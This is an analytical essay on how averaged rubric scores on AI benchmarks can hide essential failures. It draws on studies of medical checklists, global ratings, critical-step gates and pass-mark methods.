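If high scores often hid serious failures, adding a minimum standard for every part of the work should lower the pass rate substantially. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set such a minimum in *EverydayBench* for 77 requests that agents had to carry out on the live web, such as planning a trip or comparing products. Their rubrics divide each piece of work into about four components. A judge scores each from 1 to 5, where 3 means partly fulfilled, and the overall score is a weighted average. A run passes if it scores at least 85% overall and no component scores below 3.

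Of 1,463 runs, 469 (32.06%) reached 85%. Five of those, about 1%, failed because they had a component below the minimum of 3, which left a pass rate of 31.72%. If a component below 3 counts as an essential failure, high scores rarely concealed one. With a minimum of 4, the pass rate falls to 28.78%, so about 10% of the runs that reached 85% had a component below 4.

The 85% threshold had already done most of the minimum's work. If a component carries a share $s$ of the weight and scores $c$ out of 5, the overall score can't exceed

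$$1 - s\left(1 - \frac{c}{5}\right)$$

A run that scores 2 out of 5 on one component can reach the 85% needed to pass only if that component carries a quarter of the weight or less. With four equally weighted components, the other three must be perfect. A run that scores 1 on a component can pass only if that component carries less than about 19% of the weight.

On a legal rubric with 60 equally weighted criteria, the same threshold would allow nine misses, so a response could pass while missing an entire planted issue. The EverydayBench result is therefore good evidence that a high threshold protects against hidden essential failures on short rubrics, but it isn't evidence about long ones. It also applies only to that threshold. At 75%, more than half of the runs pass, and the formula would let a run pass despite failing a much more heavily weighted component.

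A component is also broader than a criterion, so it can score reasonably well despite containing an essential failure. In one task, a user planned to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, and rent it out for short stays, and asked for a quick check of the market. GPT-6 Sol noted that the property must be legally eligible, but it didn't check whether local rules allow such rentals. If they don't, the market research is worthless. Huang and colleagues class this as a need that the model failed to look into. If a judge gave that component a 3 or 4 for its other content, the minimum score would not reveal the failure. Among four of the strongest configurations, 72% of components that lost any points scored 4.

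The choice between average score and pass rate still affected the ranking. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90 across 19 configurations, each a model paired with an agent program. But GPT-6 Sol in Qwen Code rose from 17th by average score to 8th by pass rate, while GPT-6 Luna in Codex fell from 8th to 10th.

Total failures may explain the first case, in which Qwen Code succeeded as often as configurations with much better average scores. A run whose output breaks the required format scores zero on every component. A few zeros lower the average a lot, but each lowers the pass rate only as much as a near miss does. If this happened, Qwen Code's low average hid good work rather than bad.

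### Benchmarks that count essential failures

Maloo built KWBench around the distinction that Harvey's rubrics lack. Each task has five mandatory criteria, and in 74% of tasks at least one tests whether the answer avoids a specific mistake Maloo expected models to make. In one task, a manager needs an improvement plan for a difficult engineer who once sued a former employer and who alone maintains three critical systems. A conventional plan sets goals such as joining code reviews, but the engineer could later argue in court that colleagues had refused to cooperate, and the manager couldn't disprove it. Every leading model wrote a conventional plan and scored zero.

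Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on KWBench, scored zero on 158 tasks. On those tasks, it still met about 60% of the criteria that the benchmark classes as "good to have". GPT-5.4 met 55% of such criteria on the tasks where GPT-5.4 scored zero.

Whether a weighted sum would have given those answers a *high* score is less clear. KWBench gives 40% of the points to the mandatory criteria as a group. Without the gate, and with those points split equally, an answer that missed one mandatory criterion and met 60% of everything else would score

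$$0.40 \times \frac{4}{5} + 0.60 \times 0.60 = 0.68$$

That would look like mediocre work, and a careful user might well check it. An answer that missed only the mandatory criterion would score 92%, but we can't tell from Maloo's averages how many answers scored close to that.

Some of the zeros may also be too harsh. Maloo calibrated the rubrics so that a hypothetical C-grade answer would fail one or two mandatory criteria, and a C-grade answer is not always unfit for use. One model did all the judging, and no human experts attempted the tasks for comparison. On the other hand, the published results are each model's best of three runs, so they overstate how well the models usually do.

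*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) counts severe failures in medicine more carefully. It uses 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists, with ten variants of each. Three physicians rated every action that a model might plausibly recommend, 4,249 in all, on a scale from 1 to 9. An error counts as severe only if all three rated it so, and it can be either a dangerous recommendation or the omission of a vital one.

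The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, like the missing call to emergency services in the stroke example.

Wu and colleagues publish these rates beside an average score that already gives severe errors far more weight than mild ones. Mild, moderate and severe errors count in the ratio 1:8:24. The score combines precision $P$, the weighted share of a model's recommendations that were appropriate, with recall $R$, the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the model recommended:

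$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Even with these steep weights, a high score can hide an essential failure. Suppose a good answer includes one action whose omission would be severe, five whose omission would be moderate and six whose omission would be mild. The total weight is $24 + 40 + 6 = 70$. An answer that omits only the vital action, and recommends nothing inappropriate, has a recall of 46/70 and scores 79%.

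In one published case, a patient with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 cancelled the next dose and referred the patient urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro went ahead with the infusion and added preventive drugs, a slower drip, checks every 15 minutes and a warning that the next reaction could be worse. These precautions are all sensible if the infusion goes ahead, so a rubric that gave points for precautions would reward them, even though the decision to go ahead was dangerous.

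Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser who never recommends anything, and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Such an adviser can only err by omission, so the other 63% of cases contained no action whose absence all three physicians considered severe. The models' severe-harm rates across all cases therefore understate how often they omit a vital action when a case has one. If four-fifths of the worst model's severe cases involved omissions, it left out a vital action in about 20% of all cases, which is more than half of the cases that had one.

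The rates may also be too high. The automated grader often counts an action as missing when the answer only implies it. Many omissions concern counselling or follow-up, which a doctor asking a narrow question may not expect. Wu and colleagues say that the rates describe performance against their rubrics and don't estimate how often patients would be harmed.

*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) concludes that benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to clinical safety. It cites the 24.6% figure and a physician-led evaluation that found 5% to 13% of chatbot replies to real patients unsafe. The conclusion may be right, but the evidence is indirect. The high accuracy figures that the paper compares with these results come from other models answering exam-style questions, so the comparison doesn't show that the same answers scored well and were unsafe.

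### Figures that would measure masking directly

For most of these benchmarks, calculating the missing figure would require no new runs. Maloo could calculate what each zeroed answer would have scored without the gate, then publish the share of answers above 80% that failed a mandatory criterion. Wu and colleagues could report how many cases with a high $F_1$ score also contained a severe error. The stored verdicts for sudo L7 would allow the same count for failures on the point of the task. HealthBench's consensus criteria would allow a similar count of individual replies instead of another average.

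Harvey would first have to mark which criteria are essential. Without those labels, it could count the memos that failed every criterion attached to one planted issue, since a memo that overlooked the issue would fail all of them.

A masking rate reported at a single threshold could mislead, because EverydayBench's 1% depends heavily on the 85% cutoff. Designers could publish the rate at several thresholds and calculate it separately for tasks where an essential failure was possible. They can calculate Aich and colleagues' score retention from a rubric before testing any model, but only the masking rate would measure how often real answers score highly despite an essential failure.

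People would also need to recheck the failures that the judge reports, because the rarer a failure is, the larger the share of reported cases that will be mistakes. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 high-scoring answers fail the essential criterion, and that the judge catches all 10 but wrongly fails 2% of the others. It would report about 30 failures, about 20 of them false. The published rate would be about three times the true rate, though an expert could correct it by reading those 30 answers.

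## What examinations of doctors and students show

Few AI benchmarks publish a masking rate, but researchers in medical education have collected something close to one. They ask experts to watch trainees at work, fill in a checklist for each, and say separately whether the trainee is competent. Much of this work uses the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, which Ronald Harden introduced in 1975. Candidates move through timed stations and do a different task at each, such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient or putting a needle into a plastic arm. *Strengthening the planning and design of Objective Structured Clinical Examinations* (Nyangeni, ten Ham-Baloyi and van Rooyen, 2024) describes a South African nursing college where 350 to 400 students take the examination on a single day, with 8 to 10 stations and two examiners at each.

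The examiner's checklist is a rubric of observable steps, often worth one point each. A global rating is an overall judgement on a scale, for example from "not competent to perform independently" to "above average competence". Some examinations use one and some use both.

### High scores from unsafe trainees

To insert a central line, a doctor threads a tube over a guidewire into a large vein, often in the neck. Ma, Zalunardo and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing the use of global rating scale with checklists*, filmed 34 first-year residents (doctors in specialist training) doing this on a simulator. Two trained raters scored the videos with a 10-item checklist, a 21-item checklist and a global rating scale. They judged 21 residents competent and 13 not competent. All 21 competent residents scored at least 80% on the checklists, but so did 11 of the other 13. The raters therefore judged about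 a third of the high scorers (11 of 32) not competent.

All 11 had made serious errors. Five broke sterility, four let go of the guidewire for 17 to 38 seconds, and two needed more than six attempts to get into the vein. A loose wire can travel into the bloodstream, and lost wires and catheters are the most common complication in malpractice claims over central lines.

The 21-item checklist includes "Never let go of the guidewire" and "Maintain sterile technique", but each is worth one point, the same as clamping the catheter ports. A resident who let go of the wire and did everything else correctly would score 95%. Making those two items compulsory could have caught nine of the 11 residents, provided the raters marked the items as missed. It couldn't have caught the other two, because neither checklist includes the number of attempts. Those two cases illustrate Sadler's objection to preset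 criteria, though the sample is very small.

Raising the pass mark is another option, and Ma and colleagues publish enough detail to test it on the 21-item checklist:

| Pass mark | Competent residents who pass (of 21) | Incompetent residents who pass (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 21 | 10 |
| 90% | 16 | 6 |
| 100% | 2 | 0 |

All-pass grading would have rejected every incompetent resident, but also 19 of the 21 competent ones. The counts are calculated from published percentages, which imply 10 incompetent residents at the 80% mark, although the text gives 11.

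A hand off the wire for half a minute is visible on the video, so the disagreement between the experts and the checklists is hardly a matter of taste. The experts' verdicts are still open to challenge, because the two raters agreed only moderately on who was competent, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Ma and colleagues concede that someone could treat the checklist as the standard instead.

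*Diagnosing Technical Competence in Six Bedside Procedures* (Walzak, Bacchus and colleagues, 2015) found the same pattern in a larger study with much better agreement between raters. Two raters scored 218 videos of 47 residents, and their kappa for competence was between 0.84 and 1.00, depending on the procedure. A competent performance had a higher checklist score than an incompetent performance of the same procedure roughly 84% to 93% of the time. Pass marks set by the usual methods still let too many incompetent performances through, so a score that ranks people well can be unsafe for certifying them. The raters' most common reason for failing someone was a clinically significant error.

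Doctors can also perform every item on a checklist and still fall short overall. *Mind the Gap* reports on residents at Virginia Commonwealth University who were assessed on two bedside procedures. On one, 94% performed every checklist item, but only 79% met a combined standard that included a global rating. On the other, 79% performed every item, but only 48% met the combined standard. So at least 15% of residents on the first procedure and 31% on the second did everything on the list but missed the combined standard.

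The checklists may omit some of the problems that concern the experts. The systematic review *Checklists for assessment and certification of clinical procedural skills omit essential competencies* found that many checklists left out safety steps such as handwashing. Ma and colleagues cite its estimate that 30% to 50% of checklists did not assess infection control and safety. Such omissions are easy to fix once noticed, unlike a fault that depends on how several steps fit together.

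### Where checklists hold up

Critics of checklists often make the broader claim that checklists can't detect expertise. An experienced doctor may reach the diagnosis with a few well-chosen questions, while a checklist gives points to the student who asks everything. Hodges and colleagues published the best-known evidence for this in 1999.

Wood and Pugh, two researchers in Ottawa, point out that the belief that global ratings reflect growing expertise better than checklists do rests mainly on one study with two psychiatry stations. They checked it against 27 stations from an examination for internal-medicine residents in their first to fourth years. Only one station had global ratings that rose with training and checklist scores that did not. At 13 stations, both rose equally. The belief seems to be false for most tasks, at least among residents.

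The broadest comparison also favours checklists on one point. Ilgen, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales*, pooled results from 45 studies of 1,819 trainees on simulators:

| Type of consistency (1 is perfect) | Checklists | Global ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters who score the same performance | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Between items on the same form | 0.66 | 0.92 |
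| Between stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Raters agreed slightly more when they used checklists. Global ratings were more consistent across items and stations, but part of that advantage may be artificial, because almost every examination with several stations used the same global scale throughout and a new checklist at each one. The halo effect can also make ratings look consistent. In most studies, the two tools separated junior from senior trainees about equally well, and when one did better, it was usually the global rating.

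Checklist scores and global ratings had a pooled correlation of 0.76, but a strong correlation does not make them interchangeable. Ma and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.8 in their own data, after correcting for disagreement between raters, and a third of their high scorers were still unsafe. The correlation also varies widely between studies, and *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* reports only 0.19 for 144 residents.

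Better items can improve a checklist without any change to the scoring. *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier research on physical examinations. In that research, lists of signs that distinguish one likely diagnosis from another gave more generalisable scores than lists of everything a doctor might check. Finer grades may also help. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of heart ultrasound, scored 45 physicians on a checklist with five-point items. The checklist separated levels of skill and was more reliable than the global rating.

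### Professors who graded the same students three ways

Medical professors at Pusan National University in South Korea graded third-year students by checklist, by a few weighted qualities and by overall impression. Yune, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Holistic rubric vs. analytic rubric for measuring clinical performance levels*, compared the results for 488 performances of practical procedures. Under each method, students failed if they scored more than one standard deviation below that method's average.

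Of the 408 performances that passed the checklist, 14 (3.4%) failed the overall grade, far below the third in Ma's study. Of the 80 that failed the checklist, 48 passed overall. Most of these passes reflect where the pass lines fell rather than merit that the professors saw and the checklist missed. Only 46 performances failed the overall grade, so at least 34 of the 80 had to pass it however the professors ranked them. Other medical schools have also found overall grades more lenient. In *A Comparison of the Checklist Scoring Systems, Global Rating Systems*, 11% of 319 Saudi students failed on a checklist with a 70% pass mark, compared with 7.2% on the global rating.

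The Pusan professors' overall grades may also have hidden some failures, since an overall grade protects patients from a failure only if the examiner cares about it. When Yune and colleagues asked examiners what they would look at if they had to grade a procedure on one thing, only three of the 19 who answered mentioned sterility. Ten mentioned accuracy and seven mentioned proficiency.

Splitting the grade into weighted qualities would not have protected them either. The professors gave 0 to 3 points for each of four qualities, and the total was

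$$45 \times \text{proficiency} + 30 \times \text{accuracy} + 15 \times \text{sterility} + 10 \times \text{success}$$

A student whose contamination "threatened patient safety" got 1 point for sterility instead of 3, but could still score 270 out of 300 by doing everything else perfectly. The average student scored 212, with a standard deviation of 53, so a score of 270 would be more than one standard deviation above the average.

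Overall grades also depend on who gives them. In *Significance of experts' overall ratings for medical student competence*, four physicians rated the history-taking of 36 students. One gave an average of 77%, and the other three gave averages between 59% and 61%. The physicians' stations differed, which may explain part of the gap.

### Steps that nobody may miss

Many medical examiners have adopted gates, and they usually call the compulsory steps "critical". *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* (Nwokoma, Anyasi and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a Nigerian programme that trained 62 nurses, midwives and other health workers to provide a hormonal contraceptive coil. To pass a station, trainees had to get at least 80% of the ordinary steps and all of the critical ones right.

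The average score was 94%. Two trainees failed the insertion station because they missed critical steps, not because their totals were low. One made a poor decision about whether to go ahead and also forgot to steady the cervix before advancing the coil. The other cut the strings incorrectly. At a station with 38 steps, an error like that lowers the score by less than three percentage points, so both trainees could easily have passed without the rule that missing a critical step means failing. Both passed when they repeated the station.

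One trainee at the counselling station missed the critical step of establishing that the client wasn't pregnant, but Nwokoma and colleagues don't report a failure at that station. Results on the critical steps were also suspiciously good. At least 61 of the 62 trainees completed each critical step of counselling and insertion, while about a fifth missed some of the ordinary ones. Having the equipment ready was critical at the counselling station, where everyone did it, and ordinary at the insertion station, where 79% did. Trainees may try harder on steps they know are compulsory. But if the examiners could see which steps were critical, they may also have hesitated to fail a colleague on one. By hiding the severity of each criterion from the grader, sudo L7 avoids that problem.

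In *Mastery Learning Ensures Correct Personal Protective Equipment Use in Simulated Clinical Encounters*, Pokrajac, Schertzer and colleagues (2020) tested 117 emergency physicians at Stanford in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. Each physician put on and removed protective equipment in front of an examiner with a 21-item checklist. The 16 experts who set the standard made 19 items critical and required 90.2% of the remaining two. Physicians could meet that threshold only by completing both, so the pass mark was 100%.

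The physicians had already taken the hospital's online training, but they averaged 73.1% and only three passed. Six people forgot to put on the mask, and 95 skipped one of the hand-cleaning steps on the inner gloves. The online course had taught a method with a single pair of gloves, so many may never have learned that step. Under a rule that makes almost everything essential, a doctor who skips one hand rub fails just as one who forgets the mask does, although forgetting the mask is more alarming.

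The strict rule still made sense at Stanford because a physician who was wrongly failed only had to do a short practice session. An instructor demonstrated the procedure, the physicians practised, and within 20 minutes everyone could complete all 21 steps. However, the examiners knew who had failed the first time, which may have influenced the second score.

Some examiners set must-pass items and also give an overall grade. *Development and implementation of a novel, mandatory competency-based medical education simulation program* describes a course for emergency doctors in which the most important checklist items are in bold, and a doctor must complete all of them to be rated competent overall. The examiner can still fail someone for a fault that isn't on the checklist.

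### A pass mark that misses its target by one point

A high pass mark can still let students pass without completing an essential step. In *Mastery learning improves students skills in inserting intravenous access*, Friederichs, Brouwer and colleagues (2016) taught German medical students to place a drip in an arm vein. Their checklist had 21 steps worth one point each, and the pass mark was 20. The researchers write that this meant nobody could pass without correctly disinfecting the skin, but a student could miss any one step and still pass.

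A student who skips disinfection but does the other 20 steps correctly scores 20 out of 21 and passes, because disinfection is worth one point and a passing student can lose one point. The student would fail only if skipping disinfection lost them two points, or if the school required all 21 points or made disinfection compulsory.

After an hour of practice, 106 of 109 students passed with 20 or 21 points out of 21, and the other three scored 19. The average was 20.50, so 48 or 49 of those who passed had missed exactly one step. The published scores don't show which step each of them missed. Perhaps none of them skipped disinfection, but a student who missed only that step would still have passed.

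### The patient-safety method and the Angoff method

Setting a pass mark is difficult even without an essential criterion, and a small change in the mark can have a large effect on the pass rate. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* (Ho, O’Malley and Vahid Roudsari, 2025) cites a dental examination where raising the pass mark from 50% to 54.6% reduced the pass rate from 100% to 80%.

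The higher mark in that case came from a version of the Angoff method, which is common in medical education. Judges estimate how likely a barely competent candidate is to get each item right, and the average of their estimates becomes the pass mark for the total. The patient-safety method uses two pass marks, and a candidate has to reach both. Judges decide which items are essential to safety and set a higher mark for those than for the rest.

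Tappan, Freeland and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards*, applied both methods to a test in which physiotherapy students help a patient move in bed. All nine judges agreed that 14 of the 48 checklist items were essential for safety. They set the patient-safety marks both by estimating the percentage for each group of items as a whole and by averaging their Angoff estimates for the individual items.

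Tappan and colleagues also tried two methods that set a pass mark from examiners' overall verdicts. The borderline-group method uses the average score of students whom examiners consider borderline. The contrasting-groups method uses the score that best separates overall passes from overall fails. They then applied all the pass marks to the results of 92 earlier students.

| Method | Pass mark | Safety items a passing student could miss, of 14 (calculated) | Earlier students who would pass, of 92 |
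|---|---|---|---|
| Angoff | 67.8% of all items | 14 | 91 |
| Patient safety, by group | 85.0% of safety items, 66.1% of others | 2 | 89 |
| Patient safety, by item | 72.5% of safety items, 65.9% of others | 3 | 90 |
| Contrasting groups | 83.3% of all items | 8 | 66 |
| Borderline group | 86.1% of all items | 6 | 56 |

Under the Angoff pass mark, a student could miss every safety item and still pass, because the other 34 items are worth 70.8% of the total. The borderline-group pass mark would fail 39% of the students, yet someone could still miss six safety items and pass. A stricter pass mark for the total score can therefore reject many more people while giving weaker protection than a separate, fairly lenient pass mark for the safety items.

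The patient-safety method would have failed only one or two more students in this group than the Angoff method, because the average student got 95.9% of the safety items right. Like the minimum scores in EverydayBench, it mainly protected against an unusual case. It would change more results in a class of weaker or less careful students.

The group version also allows two missed safety items, although one judge commented that more than one safety error would show that a student wasn't competent. Judges who imagine a borderline student seem to allow for some mistakes, even on items they have just called essential, whereas a true gate would fail a student for missing any of those items.

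Tappan and colleagues then tested what predicted the examiners' overall verdicts on 85 students. The safety score predicted who passed, and the total score had no clear effect after accounting for safety. Each extra point on the safety score multiplied the odds of an overall pass by about 19. Only 12 students failed, so this estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range from 2 to 157. The same examiners filled in the checklist and gave the verdict, so one may have influenced the other. If the result holds up, it would suggest that supporters of gates and supporters of overall judgement disagree less than they seem to, because examiners judging the whole performance were mostly responding to the essential items.

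### Passing every station or only the total

Examinations with several stations add up scores within each station and then across stations. Examiners can require candidates to reach a total, to pass a minimum number of stations, or to pass every one. Toale, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence*, compared these rules on 13 surgical trainees in Ireland, who each performed at eight stations.

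Nine trainees reached the pass mark for the total, and all nine still passed when they were also required to pass at least half the stations. Only one trainee passed all eight stations. All seven senior trainees had passed on the total, so a rule that required passing every station would have failed at least six of them.

Requiring trainees to pass half the stations did not ensure that they had any particular skill. One station simulated emergency surgery for an injured liver, and only four of the 13 trainees passed it, so at least five of the nine who passed the examination failed that station. A hospital that wants someone to cover emergencies at night would want to know which trainees those were, though the same failure may matter less in a trainee with years of training left.

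Making that station compulsory would put a lot of weight on 15 minutes of work. Only 38% of the variation in station scores came from lasting differences between trainees. Another 39% came from particular trainees doing well or badly at particular stations, which could reflect real gaps in skill, the examiner or luck. Toale and colleagues put the reliability of the eight-station examination at 0.7 and estimate that it would need 14 stations to exceed 0.8, the level conventionally required for high-stakes decisions. The variances they publish give 0.83 for eight stations under their own formula, so the examination may be more reliable than they report. By either figure, the total score is more reliable than the score from a single station, and a candidate who has to pass every station could fail through bad luck at any of the eight.

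It is usually better to require candidates to pass a critical step than a whole station. An examiner can see whether someone let go of a wire, but the difference between a 45 and a 46 at a station depends on many small decisions that have little to do with safety.

### What carries over to AI grading

The strongest lesson for AI benchmarks is that a high pass mark on the total score doesn't ensure that those who pass have met an essential criterion. It didn't on the central-line checklist, the drip checklist or the physiotherapy test, for reasons that apply equally to chatbots. The patient-safety method would be easy to copy in benchmarks that already label their essential criteria, as ResearchRubrics does.

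A third of high-scoring residents were unsafe on one simulator in Vancouver, but that rate is a poor guide to how often a response with a high HealthBench score omits a needed emergency referral. Beginners' mistakes with a guidewire and a language model's omissions have different causes.

Medical schools can also review each item more carefully. The nine physiotherapy judges reviewed 48 items in a two-hour meeting, and the school can use those items for years. At the same pace, reviewing HealthBench's 48,562 criteria would take about 18,000 hours of expert time, and most of those criteria apply to only one conversation. AI developers would have to review a sample, rely on short lists, or let a model propose which criteria are essential.

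An examiner at a station usually sees how the candidate reached the result, which is where many of the dangerous errors occur. Even a video can miss part of this process. Ma (2014), in *Assessment of Technical Competence for Central Venous Catheterization*, found that the camera hadn't fully captured how trainees handled the sterile drape in 17 videos, and that this affected the rating in nine. An LLM judge that reads only an agent's final report sees even less of the process, so it needs a record of what the agent did before it can apply a gate on conduct.

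The evidence for global ratings comes from ratings by doctors who could do the procedure themselves, and in Ma's study they had three hours of training with the forms. The evidence therefore supports having experienced programmers review patches, as METR did, more than asking a language model for a mark out of ten.

Candidates at a timed station also have to choose what to do, because a student who checks everything may not finish. A model can add another paragraph of sensible advice with almost no trade-off, so compensation is probably a bigger problem for chatbots than for medical students.

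A failed trainee can practise and try again the same day, so medical schools can tolerate a gate that sometimes rejects good work. On a public benchmark, a mistaken zero stays in a model's average and may change which model a hospital buys. Passing also doesn't guarantee that a trainee will keep the skill. Eight days after the German students learned to place a drip, only 74.5% of those who took the test again passed. A model with fixed weights doesn't forget, but it can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so it also needs more than one test.

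## Whether essential criteria can be chosen and judged reliably

A gate requires someone to choose the essential criteria and a judge to decide whether each answer meets them. A single mistake by the judge can make the gate reject a good answer or accept a dangerous one.

### Agreement on what is essential

Human panels differ greatly in the share of items they call essential. The physiotherapy judges chose 14 of 48, while the experts at Stanford marked 19 of 21 as critical. The procedures differ, so both panels may be right.

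A measure from 1975, Lawshe's content validity ratio, turns a panel's votes into a number. If $n_e$ of $N$ members call a criterion essential, the ratio is

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

The panel's vote score is 1 when everyone votes for the criterion, 0 when the panel splits evenly and −1 when nobody votes for it. Aich and colleagues calculated it for their 60 expert-written rubrics, using GPT-5.5 to play five experts for each task. For a task about heart care in ambulances, the simulated experts included a cardiologist, a paramedic and a records auditor.

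A criterion counted as core if at least three of the five panel members voted for it. Core criteria held most of the points, so making them all compulsory would be almost as strict as all-pass grading. In 12 of the 60 rubrics, every criterion had the same share of votes, so the votes could not be used to choose among them. A designer could require all five votes, but then one eccentric panel member could prevent a criterion that guards against a real danger from becoming compulsory.

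The rubric writers' weights agreed only slightly with the panel's votes, with an average correlation of 0.195. The writers were human experts and the panel was a language model playing five roles, so the low correlation doesn't show which was right. A panel of human experts voting on the same rubrics would be much better evidence.

### Rubrics that models write

Expert time is expensive, so developers often ask a model to write the criteria. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much this reduces accuracy. Two people independently wrote yes/no criteria for each request without seeing any answers, and a senior reviewer merged the lists, keeping only criteria on which there was consensus. LLM judges then picked the better answer in each of 1,147 pairs, using no rubric, a rubric they had written, or the human-written one.

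| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Human rubrics added 22 to 28 points for these judges. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary answers, because Zhang and colleagues selected hard pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better presented. Newer models may also write better rubrics. Still, the gap is only slightly smaller for the stronger judges in the table than for the weaker ones.

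The generated rubrics left out much of what people considered necessary. Five methods of writing them recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and most of the criteria they produced matched nothing on the human list. Some of the extra criteria may be sensible ones the annotators missed. But when Zhang and colleagues rated individual criteria, 13.7% of the model-written ones were strict without being necessary, compared with 8.4% of the human ones. Those would make the worst gates, because they would reject good answers for lacking something the user doesn't need.

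The gap between model-written and human rubrics was widest on safety. Gemini 3 Flash picked the better answer in 25% to 29% of the safety pairs when it used its own rubrics, below the 50% expected from guessing. It reached 89% to 91% with human rubrics, which specified when a model should refuse.

A model-generated criterion can reverse the result. In one example, a user asks what savings of 120,000 will come to in 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric requires asking for the rate. The model's rubric checks the calculation instead, so an answer that invents a rate of 3% passes and a request for the rate fails. If the calculation were an essential criterion, a judge who applied it perfectly would still reject the right answer every time.

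Generating more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o mini was right 48.0% of the time with four generated rubrics per request and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria and 58.0% with its own full rubric. An expert with ten minutes for a task should probably write two or three essential criteria rather than edit a long list from a model.

In some fields, a real outcome can show what was essential. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 461 simulated legal consultations based on court judgments, and legal experts used the courts' findings and reasoning to write the criteria. In one consultation, a client complains of an underpaid bonus. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the facts and made no unsupported claims, but scored zero on the legal issues. It hadn't established whether any contract or policy entitled the client to the bonus, which was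 the main obstacle to the claim. A lawyer who wanted a gate for this case could take it from the judgment instead of guessing. However, most chatbot conversations leave no record of how they turned out.

### Nine faults in a rubric

Aich and colleagues also collected 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics and sorted the faults into nine kinds. Most kinds do more harm when a criterion is compulsory than when it only adds points, but making the criterion compulsory can remove one kind.

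| Fault | What is wrong | Effect on a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Uses a word such as "professional" without defining it | The result depends on the grader's taste |
| Ungrounded verification | Demands correct facts but gives no way to check them | The judge has to guess |
| Non-atomic | Puts several requirements into one criterion | A minor fault can fail the answer |
| Missing criteria | Leaves out something the request requires | The failure gets through |
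| Rigid | Demands more than the request does | Valid alternatives fail |
| Redundant | Tests the same thing twice | A good answer runs the risk of a false fail twice |
| Hackable | Rewards length, keywords or numbers of items | A bad answer can pass by padding |
| Misaligned | Tests the wrong goal | An answer can fail for doing what the user asked |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Gives the essential criterion too few points | None, if failing it sets the score to zero |

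Models aren't yet good at spotting these faults. When the researchers deliberately damaged the 60 rubrics, Claude Opus 4.8 named the right fault, or correctly found none, 56.7% of the time. It recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound and never identified ungrounded verification. A statistical classifier did better, at 75.0%, but it used the differences between each damaged rubric and its original, and a designer with a new rubric has no sound original to compare it with.

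Missing criteria are especially hard to detect by voting, because panelists rate only the criteria they are shown. When the researchers deleted half the criteria, the panel's average rating of the rest held steady, since each one still looked as essential as before.

The 17 criteria that Harvey removed because no agent could meet them are a real example of rubric error. If the 120 private tasks average 60 criteria each, these 17 were about 0.2% of the total and would barely have changed a weighted score, but under all-pass grading each one made its task impossible to complete. If they belonged to 17 different tasks, even a perfect agent could have completed no more than 86% of the benchmark.

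An easy way to find faulty criteria is to look for ones that no agent meets. Someone still has to read those criteria, since a criterion may also go unmet because it is hard. The check also misses a criterion that accepts one valid approach but wrongly fails agents that use another, because some agents will still meet it.

### Dangers that nobody listed

Even a rubric whose criteria are all well written can omit a danger that appears in a response. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) make this objection to HealthBench in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*. They argue that HealthBench penalises unsafe advice only if a physician had recorded that advice as a fault for that particular question, and that there are practically unlimited ways to give bad advice.

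In one study, four chatbots from late 2024 each answered 222 questions that patients might ask, such as how to treat a baby's fever. A physician who didn't know which chatbot had written an answer read the whole answer, marked it as acceptable or problematic, and tagged what was wrong. The share marked problematic ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama. The physicians considered 5.0% of Claude's answers unsafe, compared with 13.1% of Llama's and 13.5% of GPT-4o's.

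When asked how to get play dough out of a child's ear, GPT-4o suggested gently shaking the child's head with the ear facing down. That could injure the child's neck, or a baby's brain. Few physicians writing a rubric for that question would think to penalize shaking the head. Other dangers were easier to foresee, such as giving water to young infants, which can kill them. Several answers recommended this, and one criterion could cover that advice wherever it appears.

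The objection is weaker for omissions, because a rubric can require important information without anticipating every way of leaving it out. The physicians found such information missing from 18% to 22% of answers, depending on the chatbot. When a parent asked about a suicidal child, Llama did not recommend going to the emergency department if the child was actively suicidal. A HealthBench physician could easily have made that recommendation a criterion.

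The rates are rough because only one physician assessed each answer and "unsafe" meant any advice that could harm someone who followed it, however unlikely the harm. Draelos and colleagues also didn't score the same answers on HealthBench, so their results don't show how many unsafe answers would have scored well there.

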